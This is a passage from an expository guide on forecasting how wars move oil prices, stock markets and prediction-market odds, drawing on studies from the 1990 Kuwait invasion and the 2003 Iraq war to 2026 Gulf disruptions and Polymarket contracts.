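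The formula works badly for very large losses. With elasticities of 0.10 and 0.05, it gives a price rise of 133% if 20% of world supply is lost. If the elasticities stayed the same at every price, the exact multiple would be 0.8 raised to the power −1 ÷ 0.15, which means the price would more than quadruple. The Dallas Fed model gives a rise of 63% in the first quarter of such a loss. *Geopolitical oil price risk not a major driver of global macroeconomic fluctuations*, an earlier article by Kilian, Plante and Richter based on the model, gave 50%. These two figures were closer to what happened in 2026, when Brent rose to nearly $120, about 64% above its pre-war price.

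The model gives a smaller rise mainly because it includes stored oil. If people expect a shortage to end soon, they use their stocks instead of paying any price for new supplies. The price therefore depends on how long the loss lasts. In the model, US crude averages $98 in the first quarter of a closure, $115 in the second and $132 in the third. The simple formula ignores duration, so it gives the same rise whether the loss lasts a week or a year.

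### From gross loss to net loss

The formula should use the net loss, which is the oil still missing after other sources have replaced part of it. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day and a war stops 8 million. Pipelines carry 2 million around the blocked route, producers elsewhere add 1 million from unused wells, and governments release 2 million from emergency stocks. The net loss is 3 million barrels a day, or 3%, so the formula gives a price rise of 20% instead of the 53% it would give for the full 8 million.

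Much spare capacity is in the Gulf, and it helps only if the oil can leave the region. Caldara and colleagues find that OPEC members, especially Saudi Arabia, respond more to prices than other producers do. An average supply elasticity already includes some of that response, so a forecaster who subtracts spare capacity from the lost supply should use a lower elasticity to avoid counting the same barrels twice.

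Pipeline routes can be as exposed to attack as the shipping lanes they replace. Saudi Arabia can send about 4 million more barrels a day by pipeline to the Red Sea, but Kilian and colleagues note that the port there is within range of Iranian and Houthi missiles.

Releases from emergency stocks add to the oil supply only temporarily. *Fueling Inflation Risks* (Baumeister, Clark and Huber, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency's 2026 release was its largest ever, at 400 million barrels. Spread over 120 days, that is 3.3 million barrels a day. The release may prevent most of the price rise if normal supplies return within four months, but otherwise it only delays the rise. The stocks also have to be refilled. The United States lent its share, 172 million barrels, to companies that are due to return about 200 million by 2028.

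### Four episodes

For oil, the time to return is the number of calendar days from the last close before the event to the first close at or below that price.

| Episode | World supply lost | Price before | Highest close | Rise | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | just over 6% | $21.54 | about $40 | almost 90% | 169 days |
| Abqaiq, September 2019 | about 5%, briefly | about $60 | about $69 | 15% | about 18 days |
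| Ukraine, 2022 | little at first | just under $100 | nearly $130 | almost 30% | about 8 weeks |
| Israel–Iran, June 2025 | none | $69 | $79 | 14% | 12 days |

*The prices for 1990–91 are for US crude and the others for Brent.*

The simple formula would have predicted a rise in oil prices of about 40% after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which was far too low, and 33% after the attack on Abqaiq in 2019, which was far too high.

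After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, traders feared that the market would lose much more oil than it already had, and some observers thought Iraq would go on to take Saudi Arabia. Kilian and colleagues find that uncertainty about the oil price rose by more than the actual loss can explain, but that fear of losing close to 20% of world supply would explain it. The price peaked in October, more than two months after the invasion. Goldman Sachs's much larger figure of 172% for the rise must start from the low of about $15 earlier that summer. The price was back at its pre-invasion level on the first full day of the air war. Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil was still off the market, but Saudi Arabia and others had replaced most of it.

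The attack on the Saudi processing plant at Abqaiq on 14 September 2019 cut oil production by more in a day than almost any earlier event. Brent jumped 15% on the next trading day. The day after, Saudi officials said output would be back to normal by the end of the month, and the price lost about half of its gain. Saudi Arabia kept up its exports by drawing on stored oil. Losing 5% of supply for two weeks reduces the year's total by less than 1%, which inventories can easily cover.

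After Russia invaded Ukraine, Brent rose almost 30% in two weeks and was back at its earlier level after around eight, according to *Geopolitical risk and oil prices* (Ferrari Minesso, Lappe and Rößler, 2023). Most of the rise came from worries that sanctions, or Russia itself, would keep Russian oil from its usual buyers. Brent was above $120 again in June, so the first return to the earlier level was a poor guide to the average price that year.

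The energy newsletter MEES reported that neither Israel nor Iran attacked the Gulf's oil facilities during their war in June 2025, and that exports continued as normal. Brent stood at $69 on the eve of the war, closed at $78.85 on 19 June, and briefly passed $80 after the United States joined the war on 22 June. By 24 June, when Israel agreed to a ceasefire, Brent was below its pre-war price, according to Energy Connects' *Oil Extends Drop as Trump Forges Middle East Ceasefire Agreement* (2025). McDonnell (2025), in *Iran's missing energy crisis is a win for 'drill, baby, drill'*, put the risk premium at up to $12 a barrel, but measured it from roughly $65 instead of $69.

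A prediction market gives a rough check on that premium. Kilian and colleagues report that the odds of Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz in 2025 reached 53% on Polymarket, and that Goldman Sachs expected a closure to push Brent to $110, which was $41 above the pre-war price. A 53% chance of a $41 rise implies a premium of about $22, but the actual rise was about half that. Timing may explain part of the gap, because a closure in November would have settled the contract as "yes" without making oil scarce in the summer. Traders may also have expected any closure to be short.

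Oil returned to its old price within six months in all four cases, but it took until 1986 to do so after the Iranian Revolution and never did after the 1973 war. With those two included, the base rate for recovery within six months is four in six, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 30% to 90%.

### When geopolitical risk lowers the price

War can also make oil cheaper. Brent rose 5% immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then fell by around 25% within 14 days as traders began to worry about a recession. Frightened households and companies spend, travel and invest less, which reduces demand for oil.

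Ferrari Minesso and colleagues estimated how the Brent price responded, on average, to rises in global geopolitical risk between 2000 and 2023, using Caldara and Iacoviello's newspaper index. A typical rise had no clear effect at first and lowered the price by about 1.2% after three months. That rise was only about a tenth as large as the index's level after the 2001 attacks. If the effect grows in proportion, a shock as large as the one in 2001 would lower the price by about 12%.

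The effect on oil prices depended on where the shock originated. Tensions involving China, Israel, Russia or Venezuela immediately raised Brent by 0.8% to 1.5%. After three months, most of these effects were no longer statistically significant, but the price was still 2% higher following Russian shocks. The researchers had no separate index for Iran or Iraq and used Israel's as the nearest substitute, so their results provide little direct evidence about a war in the Gulf.

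*How US financial markets react to geopolitical shocks hitting oil supply* (Ferrari Minesso, Lopes Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares shocks that disrupted the oil supply with shocks that did not, where both were large enough to lower US stocks by 10% in the first month. Those that disrupted supply raised the oil price by around 30% and kept it above its earlier level for about two quarters, while the others lowered it slightly. An average across all wars and crises combines the two types, so it is of little use for forecasting the oil price after either.

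*The Effects of Geopolitical Oil Price Shocks* (Verduzco-Bustos and Zanetti, 2026) reports the largest published effect. It estimates how the oil market responds using 395 days on which newspaper coverage of geopolitical threats more than tripled. For each, it measures the change in oil futures prices from the trading day before to the trading day after. A 1% fall in production went with an 11.5% rise in the oil price, nearly double the figure in earlier studies of supply shocks in general. The rise faded sooner than after an ordinary supply shock.

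Multiplying 11.5% by the size of an expected loss would be a mistake. By this arithmetic, losing 20% of world supply would raise the price by 230%. In these episodes the price rose partly because traders feared further losses, but the ratio attributes the whole rise to the few barrels actually lost. Some of the selected days also had little to do with war, such as the day in March 2020 when oil fell 10% after Russia and OPEC failed to agree on production. Verduzco-Bustos and Zanetti obtained similar results with an index limited to threats to the oil supply, which makes this second problem less serious.

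### Reading the futures curve

The futures curve is the set of prices today for oil delivered in successive future months. Suppose it was flat at $70 before a war and now looks like this:

| Delivery | Futures price | Above the pre-war price |
|---|---|---|
| Next month | $95 | $25 |
| In 3 months | $86 | $16 |
| In 6 months | $78 | $8 |
| In 12 months | $73 | $3 |

Traders seem to expect about two-thirds of the increase to disappear within six months and almost all of it within a year. The current futures curve should be compared with the whole pre-war curve, because any decline already in the pre-war curve would otherwise be counted as recovery from the war.

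A futures price also includes a risk premium. If airlines will pay extra for protection against a price spike, the six-month price might be $78 even though traders expect $76. If producers are keener than buyers to lock in a price, the futures price will be lower than the price traders expect.

The futures curve can show a large expected fall much more easily than a large expected rise. If oil cost $80 today and traders expected it to cost $120 in six months, they would buy it now, store it and sell it later. Their purchases would raise today's price until the gap roughly matched the cost of storage and interest. A nearly flat curve at a high price may therefore mean that traders expect trouble and have already bid up today's price.

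The futures price is an average of possible prices, weighted by probability, so it can be far from any likely outcome. In one of the Dallas Fed scenarios, a closed strait has a 58% chance of still being closed the following quarter. US crude would average $115 if the strait stayed closed and $68 if it reopened. The expected price is 0.58 × 115 + 0.42 × 68, or about $95, but the actual price is unlikely to be near $95. The chance that oil will be below $80 is about 42%, which can't be calculated from the futures price alone.

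Oil futures have not predicted later prices very well. Over horizons of up to a year, researchers have mostly found them about as accurate as assuming that the price will not change. In June 2014, Brent futures for delivery at the end of 2015 cost more than $100 a barrel, but the actual price at the end of 2015 was under $40. A no-change forecast would have been just as bad. Baumeister and colleagues describe the no-change forecast as a tough benchmark to beat, because oil prices move mostly on news that nobody has yet.

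A steep futures curve may be more informative during a war than in calm times, because traders can see that a disruption is temporary. The curve sloped down after the invasions of Kuwait and Ukraine, and prices later fell. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, so a sensible central forecast might lie between today's price and the futures price. In the invented example, the halfway point between $95 today and the six-month futures price of $78 is about $86.

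### What options add

Option prices show how wide a range of oil prices traders consider possible. A call option gives its owner the right to buy oil at a fixed price. Suppose the three-month futures price is $86, a call at $100 costs $5.45 and a call at $101 costs $5.20. Buying the $100 call and selling the $101 call costs 25 cents. If oil is above $101 when the options expire, the pair pays $1, and if it is below $100, the pair pays nothing. The pair is almost the same as an event contract on whether oil will end above $100, and its price implies a probability of about 25%.

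Repeating this at other prices gives the whole distribution. When only the implied volatility is available, a forecaster can get a rough version by assuming percentage changes follow a bell curve. An implied volatility of 60% a year means a typical move of 60% × √0.25, or 30%, over three months. With a futures price of $86, that gives a 26% chance of ending above $100 and a 30% chance of ending at or below the pre-war $70. The chance that the contract touches $70 at some point in the three months is higher, at about 54%, because the price can reach $70 and then rise again.

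These probabilities are usually too high for the outcomes people most want to insure against. A refinery may knowingly pay 25 cents for a one-in-five chance of receiving a dollar if the dollar would arrive when high oil prices are hurting its business. There is no fixed correction, but in an oil crisis a forecaster should set the chance of a further spike slightly below these probabilities.

Options also can't isolate the chance of a supply disruption. Kilian and colleagues point out that option prices combine the risk of losing oil with the risk of a deep recession, in unknown proportions. In their model, more than half of the uncertainty about oil prices comes from the wider economy. The largest jump in uncertainty since the 1970s came in the financial crisis of 2008. A forecaster has to get the odds of a blocked shipping route from another source, such as an event contract, and can then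 use options to check the resulting range of prices.

### Forecasting a whole distribution

In their November 2026 paper, Baumeister and colleagues forecast what would happen to oil prices if the world's oil inventories fell to a record low. They give a range of prices for each month, with probabilities, instead of a single price path.

The forecast starts from an assumed path for oil inventories in developed countries. Inventories fall steadily from the end of February 2026 and reach their historical minimum, set in February 1977, at the end of June. They stay there for a year, then recover half of the loss over six months. The path is based on expert judgement, so the model does not estimate how likely it is.

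They then use monthly data going back to 1975 to estimate how the oil market behaves. The model has seven variables, including the price of Brent, fuel consumption, oil stocks and the number of drilling rigs, and it uses the previous 12 months of each to predict the next month. One part of the model is linear, so halving a change in stocks halves its effect. The other part consists of 250 small decision trees for each variable. A tree sorts past months by yes-or-no questions, such as whether stocks were below average, and takes the average outcome in each group. Adding the trees' results together allows a fall in stocks to have a much larger effect when stocks are already low. The model also allows the size of random shocks to change over time, so the range of outcomes widens in turbulent periods.

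The researchers forecast the price by simulating the market month by month, drawing random shocks for each month. After each month, they replace the simulated level of stocks with the level in their scenario and let the other variables respond. Repeating the whole simulation many times produces a distribution of prices for every month. For example, the share of simulations with oil above $200 is the probability of that outcome.

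The median forecast stays just below $100 until June 2026 because falling oil inventories cover the shortage, so prices in those months are a poor guide to the later rise. The median approaches $150 by the end of the year and peaks near $166 in mid-2027, in March 2026 dollars. By then the risks are skewed towards higher prices, and the probability of a price above $200 rises from 8% to 28% during 2027.

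The same simulations can be used to estimate two probabilities that forecasters often confuse: the chance that a price will be above a threshold in a given month, and the chance that it will pass the threshold in any month before a deadline. To estimate the second, the researchers take the highest price in each simulation. For petrol, they assume the price rises 2.5 cents a gallon for every dollar increase in the price of a barrel of oil. In Oklahoma, where petrol is cheapest, the chance that it is above $5 a gallon in November 2026 is 4%, but the chance that it passes $5 in at least one month by mid-2027 is 52%. Part of the difference comes from the later deadline, because the median price is higher by then.

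The scenario gave a price of $140 for October 2026, reasonably close to the actual price of $125. This is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the scenario knowing about the emergency release that came after February 2026, even though the estimates use almost no data from after that month. Brent futures had also fallen to $95.66 by the end of November, well below the scenario's path towards $150, but physical cargoes can cost much more than futures in a shortage.

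Baumeister and colleagues also tested the model without any scenario, on data from January 2020 to February 2026. They scored its estimates of the price oil had a 5% chance of falling below and the price it had a 5% chance of exceeding. For the upper estimate, the score penalises an outcome above it 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below. If the ratio of the model's score to a no-change forecast's score is under 1, the model did better.

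| Months ahead | Score ratio, low prices | Score ratio, high prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The model was much better a year ahead but hardly better three months ahead, the horizon of many questions about wars. The decision trees are the main reason to trust the model in an extreme shortage, and they helped a lot with high prices one month ahead. The full model's ratio there was 0.65, compared with 0.92 for a purely linear model with changing volatility. The trees added very little at longer horizons. At 12 months, the linear model's ratios were 0.46 and 0.60, almost the same as the full model's. The trees may matter more when oil inventories are nearly empty, but the test period ended before that happened. The historical minimum for inventories also dates from a time when the world used much less oil, so the model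 has few relevant months to learn from.

The 28% chance of oil above $200 applies only if stocks follow the assumed path, which the researchers describe as a low-probability event. An overall forecast also requires estimates of the chance of that scenario and the chance of oil above $200 without it. If those are 20% and 1%, the overall probability is 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 6%. If the chance of the scenario were 40%, the overall probability would be about 12%. At these levels, the forecast depends as much on judging how long the oil will stay cut off as on modelling how the shortage would affect the price.

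## Measuring what markets expect a war to do before it starts

Market prices before a war reflect both how likely the war is and how much damage investors expect it to do, but a price alone doesn't show how much is due to each. In 2002, a small betting exchange in Ireland provided a running probability that Saddam Hussein would lose power in Iraq. Three economists used it to estimate the effects of the Iraq war before the war began.

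### One price and two unknowns

If war and peace are the only possible outcomes, the weighting used earlier for the invented index can be written as

price today = p × price if war + (1 − p) × price if peace

where p is the chance of war. In early February 2003, oil cost about $35 a barrel and the betting exchange put p at about 75%. Many pairs of prices fit those two facts:

| Price if peace | Price if war | Effect of war |
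|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | $30.00 | −$20 |
| $35.00 | $35.00 | none |
| $27.50 | $37.50 | +$10 |
| $20.00 | $40.00 | +$20 |

In every row, three-quarters of the war price plus a quarter of the peace price comes to $35. So even someone who knows the exact chance of war can't tell from one day's price whether war would raise or lower oil prices.

A second observation solves the problem, as long as the war price and the peace price have not changed in the meantime. Suppose oil had cost $32 when the chance of war was 45%. The price then rose by $3 while the chance rose by 30 points, so going from certain peace to certain war would add $3 ÷ 0.30, or $10. The peace price is $35 − 0.75 × $10 = $27.50, and the war price is $37.50. In general,

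change in price = (price if war − price if peace) × change in p

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to war, so researchers collect many pairs of changes and fit a line through them (a regression). The slope of the line is the estimated effect of war.

The same arithmetic can correct an ordinary event study, which measures how much a price changes when an event happens. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) divides that change by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the event beforehand. Suppose war breaks out when its probability was already 90%. The invented index, which stands at 1,000 in peace and 900 in war, falls only from 910 to 900, and dividing that 10-point fall by 0.1 gives the full effect of 100 points. Using a mistaken probability of 50% would give an effect of only 20 points.

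Snowberg and colleagues use half-hourly prediction-market odds from the 2004 American presidential election to estimate that a Bush victory raised the S&P 500 by 2.1%. Without those odds, a researcher would have had to choose a starting time, an ending time and a prior probability. They try 27 plausible combinations of these, and the estimates range from −7.5% to +12.8%, with only one at 2.1%.

### The Saddam contracts

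*What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) uses probabilities from contracts traded on the exchange Tradesports. The contracts paid $10 if Saddam was no longer Iraq's leader by the end of December 2002, March 2003 or June 2003. The data run from 24 September 2002 to 6 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. The June contract implied a probability of 80% in late September. That probability fell to 37% on 21 November, a week after Iraq agreed to admit weapons inspectors, and was back at 75% by 6 February, the day after Secretary of State Colin Powell made the American case to the United Nations.

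Only about 2,500 to 3,000 people traded the contracts, and trading in the June contract totaled about $78,000, compared with $900 billion in S&P 500 futures in January 2003 alone. But the contract's price moved sensibly with the news and had a correlation of 0.88 with the "Saddameter", the odds of an invasion that the journalist William Saletan published on Slate. Saletan told the researchers that he never looked at stock or oil markets and did not know that anyone was betting on the war.

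The probability of Saddam's removal could differ from the probability of war, because he might have gone into exile or held on to power past the deadline despite an invasion. If traders had thought a peaceful removal likely, the contract should have traded above Saletan's odds of an invasion, but it consistently traded below them. The June contract's price was therefore a fair substitute for the probability of war. The March contract's price became a worse substitute as its deadline approached, and the contract expired worthless after the war had begun.

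### What war would do to oil and stocks

Leigh and colleagues ran the regression in several ways. The table gives the implied effect of moving from no chance of war to certainty.

| Data compared | Oil | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily levels | +$9.17 | −26% |
| One-day changes | +$5.38 | −3.5% |
| One-day changes, allowing the contract two extra days to react | +$10.01 | −11% |
| Five-day changes | +$11.24 | −14.5% |
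| Ten-day changes | +$10.49 | −20% |
| Twenty-day changes | +$13.09 | −18.5% |

Their central estimates are that war would raise the price of oil by about $10 and lower US stocks by about 15%, so each ten-point rise in the probability of war adds about $1 to oil and takes about 1.5% off stocks. With oil at $35 and a 75% chance of war, this implies an oil price of $27.50 without war and $37.50 with it, as in the earlier example.

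The one-day estimates are low because the contract traded thinly and reacted late. If news breaks on Monday and the contract moves on Tuesday, the regression pairs Monday's fall in stocks with an unchanged contract price, which pulls the slope towards zero. Measuring changes over longer periods reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent observations. The sample contains only four or five separate 20-day periods, in which the risk of war fell once and rose once. Estimates from daily levels are the least reliable, because two series that drift over time can move together by chance for a few months.

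The oil estimate is much more certain than the stock estimate. Different methods give mostly similar results for oil, but their results for stocks differ by a factor of seven. Even the preferred five-day estimate for stocks has a 95% interval from about −3% to −26%.

Oil futures also showed how long traders expected the effect to last. They expected war to add about $11 to the spot price, $5 to oil for delivery in June 2003, $2 to oil for delivery at the end of that year, and nothing to prices in 2004 and 2005. The futures gave only weak evidence of a fall of about $1.50 in the more distant years, although some politicians and businessmen hoped a free Iraq would supply the world with large amounts of cheap oil.

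Turkey, which borders Iraq, had the most exposed stock market of the 45 that Leigh and colleagues examined. Its shares lost 6.6% in dollars for each ten-point rise in the probability of war, compared with 2.1% in Israel and 1.1% for the world index. Markets that usually swing with the world index lost more, as did those of oil importers. Multiplying the Turkish figure by ten gives a loss of 66% from war, which shows the danger of extrapolating to probabilities of 0 and 100% from data that cover only the range from 37% to 80%.

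### The range behind the average

An average fall of 15% could mean that stocks would fall 15% in every likely war, or that they would fall little in most and very far in a few. Option prices can help distinguish these cases. From options on the S&P 500, Leigh and colleagues worked out how much probability investors gave to each level of the index four months ahead. They measured how this distribution changed with the price of the Saddam contract, and used that to estimate what it would be at a 0% and a 100% chance of war. They then looked for the set of war effects that, added to the peacetime distribution, would produce the wartime one.

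| Effect of war on the S&P 500 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fall of 0–15% | 70% |
| Fall of 15–30% | 20% |
| Fall of more than 30% | 10% |

These probabilities include a correction for investors' willingness to overpay for protection against a crash. They imply an average loss of 13%, and the other 2 points are the discount investors would want for bearing the extra risk. The method assumes that the damage from war is unrelated to anything else that might happen to the economy. That is doubtful, because a weak economy would probably suffer more from an oil shock.

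By the time war is certain, the index has already fallen by 15%, the average across the possible outcomes. Because the range is lopsided, the true damage is smaller than that in seven cases out of ten. Stocks will therefore probably rise after the war starts, but there is a smaller chance of a further fall, which could be very large. Leigh and colleagues made this argument in March 2003, before the invasion.

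### News that moves both series

Anything that raises the chance of war and independently moves oil or stocks will distort the slope. A strike in Venezuela was cutting oil supplies during the same months, so Leigh and colleagues added the yield on bonds of Venezuela's state oil company to the oil regressions to control for the disruption. They also re-estimated the slopes using only the movements in the contract that Saletan's odds could predict. This removes random noise in the betting and the possibility that bettors were copying the oil market. The estimated effects were larger, at $12 for oil and 44% for stocks in the daily data, but very imprecise.

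Neither remedy deals with news that changes how bad traders expect a war to be. Suppose oil would cost $40 in war and $30 in peace, and the chance of war is 50%, so oil costs $35. Inspectors then find chemical warheads. The chance of war rises to 60%, and traders raise the war price to $42 because they fear a dirtier war. Oil rises to 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 30 = $37.20. A rise of $2.20 for ten percentage points implies that war would add $22 to the price, but the true gap was $10 before the news and $12 after it. In a real case, inspectors found empty chemical warheads on 16 January 2003, and Saletan's odds would have moved with the same news.

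Leigh and colleagues had their own reason to suspect that the stock estimate was too large. A 15% loss came to $1.1 trillion, while economic models put the cost of the war at 1% or 2% of a year's output. Interest rates could not explain the gap, because bond yields fell as war became more likely, which should have supported share prices. The researchers suggest that investors may have been learning about the Bush administration's foreign policy in general, including the chance of later wars, in which case the 15% would reflect more than the Iraq war.

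Amihud and Wohl (2003), in *Political News and Stock Prices*, found a weaker link in nearly the same period. A ten-point rise in the March contract lowered US stocks by 1.6% over three days, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The effect for the June contract was less than half as large and could easily have been zero. Between 6 February and 14 March, the last weeks before the war, they found no significant effect on the S&P 500. They argue that the news was mixed because Saddam's fall was expected to bring cheaper oil and less terrorism as well as a costly war.

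Brune and colleagues instead used Saletan's odds of war, which they followed to 18 March. A rise of ten percentage points in those odds lowered the S&P 500 by about 11 index points, or some 1.3%, in the short run and by about twice that in the long run. All three studies find that stocks fall as war becomes more likely, but a forecaster using their figures should treat the 15% as the middle of a very wide range.

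### Rigobon and Sack's approach

Rigobon and Sack (2003), in *The Effects of War Risk on U.S. Financial Markets*, studied war risk without using a measure of the probability of war. They picked 21 days between January and early April 2003 when war news seemed to dominate the markets, and compared them with 21 nearby days. Average price changes revealed little because good and bad war news largely cancelled out. But markets moved much more on the war-news days, and the variance of daily S&P 500 returns was three times as high.

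They assume that only war news was more intense on those days and that other news was as intense as usual. Then

effect on stocks per unit of bond yield = (covariance on war days − covariance on other days) ÷ (variance of yield on war days − variance on other days)

Covariance measures how far stocks and bond yields move together. Ordinary economic news adds about the same amount to the covariance on days with war news as on other days, so subtracting one from the other leaves the part due to war. Nobody has measured the war news itself, so the result is a ratio of its effects on different markets. War news bad enough to lower the two-year Treasury yield by 0.25 percentage points also lowered the S&P 500 by 4.6% and raised the price of oil for delivery a year ahead by 73 cents.

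The two sets of results can be compared by scaling them to the same change in the ten-year bond yield. Leigh and colleagues estimate that war would lower the yield by about two-thirds of a percentage point. In Rigobon and Sack's data, the 4.6% fall in stocks accompanied a 0.26-point fall in the yield. Scaling their figures up to a two-thirds-point fall gives a drop of about 12% in stocks and a rise of nearly $2 in year-ahead oil. These are close to Leigh and colleagues' estimates of a 15% fall in stocks and a $2 rise in oil for delivery at the end of 2003.

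The agreement is encouraging, though the two samples share a month of data and Rigobon and Sack's includes the start of the war. Rigobon and Sack also chose their war days partly from market commentary, and commentators tend to mention war on days when prices have moved a lot. That could inflate their estimates that war accounted for at least 28% of the variance of stocks over the three months and at least 12% for year-ahead oil.

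### When the invasion came

According to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War*, Wolfers said the market had absorbed about 95% of the war's effect by mid-March. By that estimate, the invasion on 20 March should have lowered stocks by less than 1%, the remaining 5% of a total 15% fall. But Brune and colleagues find that the S&P 500 averaged about 48 points (5% or 6%) higher in the weeks after the invasion than in the weeks before it.

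Once the fighting began, a higher price for the Saddam contracts meant that traders expected the war to end sooner, rather than that war was more likely. Amihud and Wohl find that between 17 March and 11 April a ten-point rise in the June contract was associated with a gain of about 3% in the S&P 500. The contract accounted for more than 40% of the variation in daily returns, compared with almost none before the war. Oil now fell by about 3% for each ten-point rise in the April contract.

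On 21 March, with the early attacks going well, stocks rose 2.3% and year-ahead oil fell 56 cents. On 24 March, after a weekend of apparent setbacks, stocks fell 3.5% and oil rose 52 cents, as Rigobon and Sack report. A forecaster who carried the pre-war slope past 20 March would have got the sign wrong on both days. Before using any such slope, a forecaster needs to ask what new information would move the contract.

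### The war puzzle

The rise in March 2003 fits what Brune and colleagues call the war puzzle, in which stocks fall before an expected war but rise when it starts. Investors had expected five of the eight war starts that Brune and colleagues studied (Poland in 1939, Vietnam, the 1991 air campaign, Afghanistan and Iraq), and US stocks rose around all five.

No betting odds exist for the older wars, so the researchers counted New York Times articles instead. For 1939, they counted articles containing both "war" and "Poland". They first checked the method on Iraq, where the daily count correlated at 0.66 with Saletan's odds. In the summer of 1939, each additional article was associated with a fall of about 0.28 points in the Dow, which stood at around 140. The link was also negative before the 1991 air campaign and before Vietnam, though for Vietnam it was weak, and the count explained only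 about 5% of daily movements. The run-up to the war in Afghanistan was too short to test.

The two-scenario formula explains why stocks fall less when an expected war starts than when a surprise war does. It cannot explain why stocks would rise at the start of a war, because it assumes stock prices are lowest when war is certain.

Several explanations fail to account for the rise in stocks when war breaks out. Stimulus from American war spending doesn't explain why German shares also rose in 2003, and it should have lifted stocks earlier, as war became more likely. Investors' dislike of not knowing the odds doesn't explain the rise either, because a chance of war can't be worse than certain war, however vague the odds. If investors had been waiting to learn whether to buy shares suited to war or to peace, arms makers should have risen when war broke out and airlines should not have. Brune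 and colleagues find that travel shares such as airlines rose most and that arms makers did not rise significantly.

This last result fits the pre-war estimates well. Leigh and colleagues found that the threat of war had hurt airlines about as much as any sector and had barely helped defence companies. The shares that gained most when war broke out were therefore among those that had lost most beforehand, as one would expect if investors had discounted them while the outcome was uncertain and then removed the discount. Brune and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind, in which investors pay less for shares when the range of possible outcomes is wide.

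The option prices from 2003 suggest a simpler answer. If most wars turn out better than the average outcome investors have allowed for, stocks should usually rise once an expected war starts. With a 70% chance of a rise each time, stocks would rise in all five of five wars about 17% of the time. This explanation remains uncertain, because the 70% comes from a single war and refers to the following three or four months. The 2003 rise also seems to have started too early to be explained by good battlefield news. The date that best separates the low prices from the high ones is 18 March, just after President Bush's ultimatum to Saddam and two days before the first strike.

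If uncertainty lowers stock prices, later returns should also be higher. *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* found that more discussion of war in 160 years of New York Times articles predicted higher stock returns afterwards. The effect is small, explaining 1.35% of the variation in returns not used to fit the model. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton found no relationship between geopolitical threats and later world stock returns, so this support for the explanation is tentative.

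The broadest test is *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, in which Massimo Guidolin and Eliana La Ferrara examine 101 conflicts, 72 of them internal, that began between the early 1970s and 2004. In 12% of the conflicts, US stocks had significantly positive abnormal returns around the start. Chance alone would produce a significant result, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. National stock markets in general rose more often than they fell. Todesco describes the reaction as a "collective sigh of relief" in Bocconi University's summary of the research, *Something Skyrockets. The Markets' Reaction to War*.

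That is too strong for most of the cases, since US stocks showed no significant gain in 88% of them. Many were small civil wars of little concern to American investors. The data are also weekly, so a fall on Monday that reversed by Friday would not show up. Conflicts starting in the Middle East had a significant effect on oil futures in 73% of cases, with the price falling in 46% and rising in only 27%. A forecaster who assumes that oil will jump on the first day of a Middle Eastern war overlooks how often traders have already bid up the price in anticipation.

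For a war that everyone expects, the most useful adjustment to a forecast is to stop assuming a first-day fall. Five cases are too few to establish a firm probability, but it seems reasonable to put the chance of a rise at 50% or more, with some allowance for a large loss if the war goes badly. For a surprise attack, the forecaster should expect a fall.

### Whether markets see wars coming

All of this depends on how well investors judge the chance of war in advance. The Iraq war was an easy test because it followed months of troop movements and public debate. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) uses government bond yields to study every war between or within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors demand a higher yield when they fear a war will leave a government unable to repay them, so a rise in yields can indicate how worried they are. He finds that investors tended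 to underestimate the risk of war.

A jump in yields when fighting starts does not by itself prove that investors were complacent. Suppose investors give each of 100 crises a 20% chance of war, and 20 wars follow. Their probabilities are exactly right, yet yields will jump in all 20 wars because the chance of war rises from 20% to 100%. Anyone who looks only at those 20 will conclude that investors underestimated the risk. A fair test must also include the 80 crises that ended peacefully.

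Even when investors really have underestimated a war, the cause can be either a lack of information or mistaken beliefs about how likely or costly the conflict would be, a distinction that *Pricing Conflict Risk* (Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño, 2023) makes. Investors who only lack information will sometimes overestimate the risk and sometimes underestimate it, and a forecaster can't improve on their prices without knowing something they don't. If investors are consistently too optimistic, the forecaster should estimate a higher probability of war than the market does.

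Investors can also notice a growing danger and still underestimate it. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) finds that Nordic bond yields reflected significant increases in the perceived risk of war around major events before the Second World War. This is evidence against the view that many people in the Nordic countries saw no increased threat, which would help to excuse their governments for mobilising late.

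For most of history, nobody traded the probability of war directly, so bond yields have to serve as a rough guide. Event contracts now price that probability for many conflicts, but they can predict a war correctly and still misjudge its date. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that a week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of a strike by that date at 20% and by the end of the year at 75%.

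## Reading prediction-market contracts with deadlines

The 20% and 75% chances of a strike on Iran came from two contracts in the same series on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a blockchain, a public digital ledger. IBTimes UK's *Suspected Insiders Reportedly Made Nearly £780K Betting on a US Strike* reports that traders exchanged $529 million in contracts on when a strike would happen, including about $90 million in the 28 February contract. Turning such prices into a forecast requires knowing exactly what event each contract pays out on and how its price relates to the prices for other dates.

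### How the contracts trade

Each Polymarket contract has a Yes share and a No share. Anyone can exchange a dollar's worth of a digital currency tied to the dollar for one share of each. The winning share later pays a dollar, so the two prices add up to about a dollar. If one trader bids 20 cents for Yes and another bids 80 cents for No, the exchange uses their combined dollar to create a new pair of shares. The ledger shows the price, size and accounts of every trade, but not who owns the accounts.

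The CFTC supervises Kalshi, the other large prediction market, which requires customers to provide government identification. Polymarket listed its Iran contracts on an international site that American regulators do not oversee. Kalshi charges a fee of about 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price. At 20 cents the fee is 1.1 cents, so the event must have about a 21% chance, rather than 20%, for a buyer to break even.

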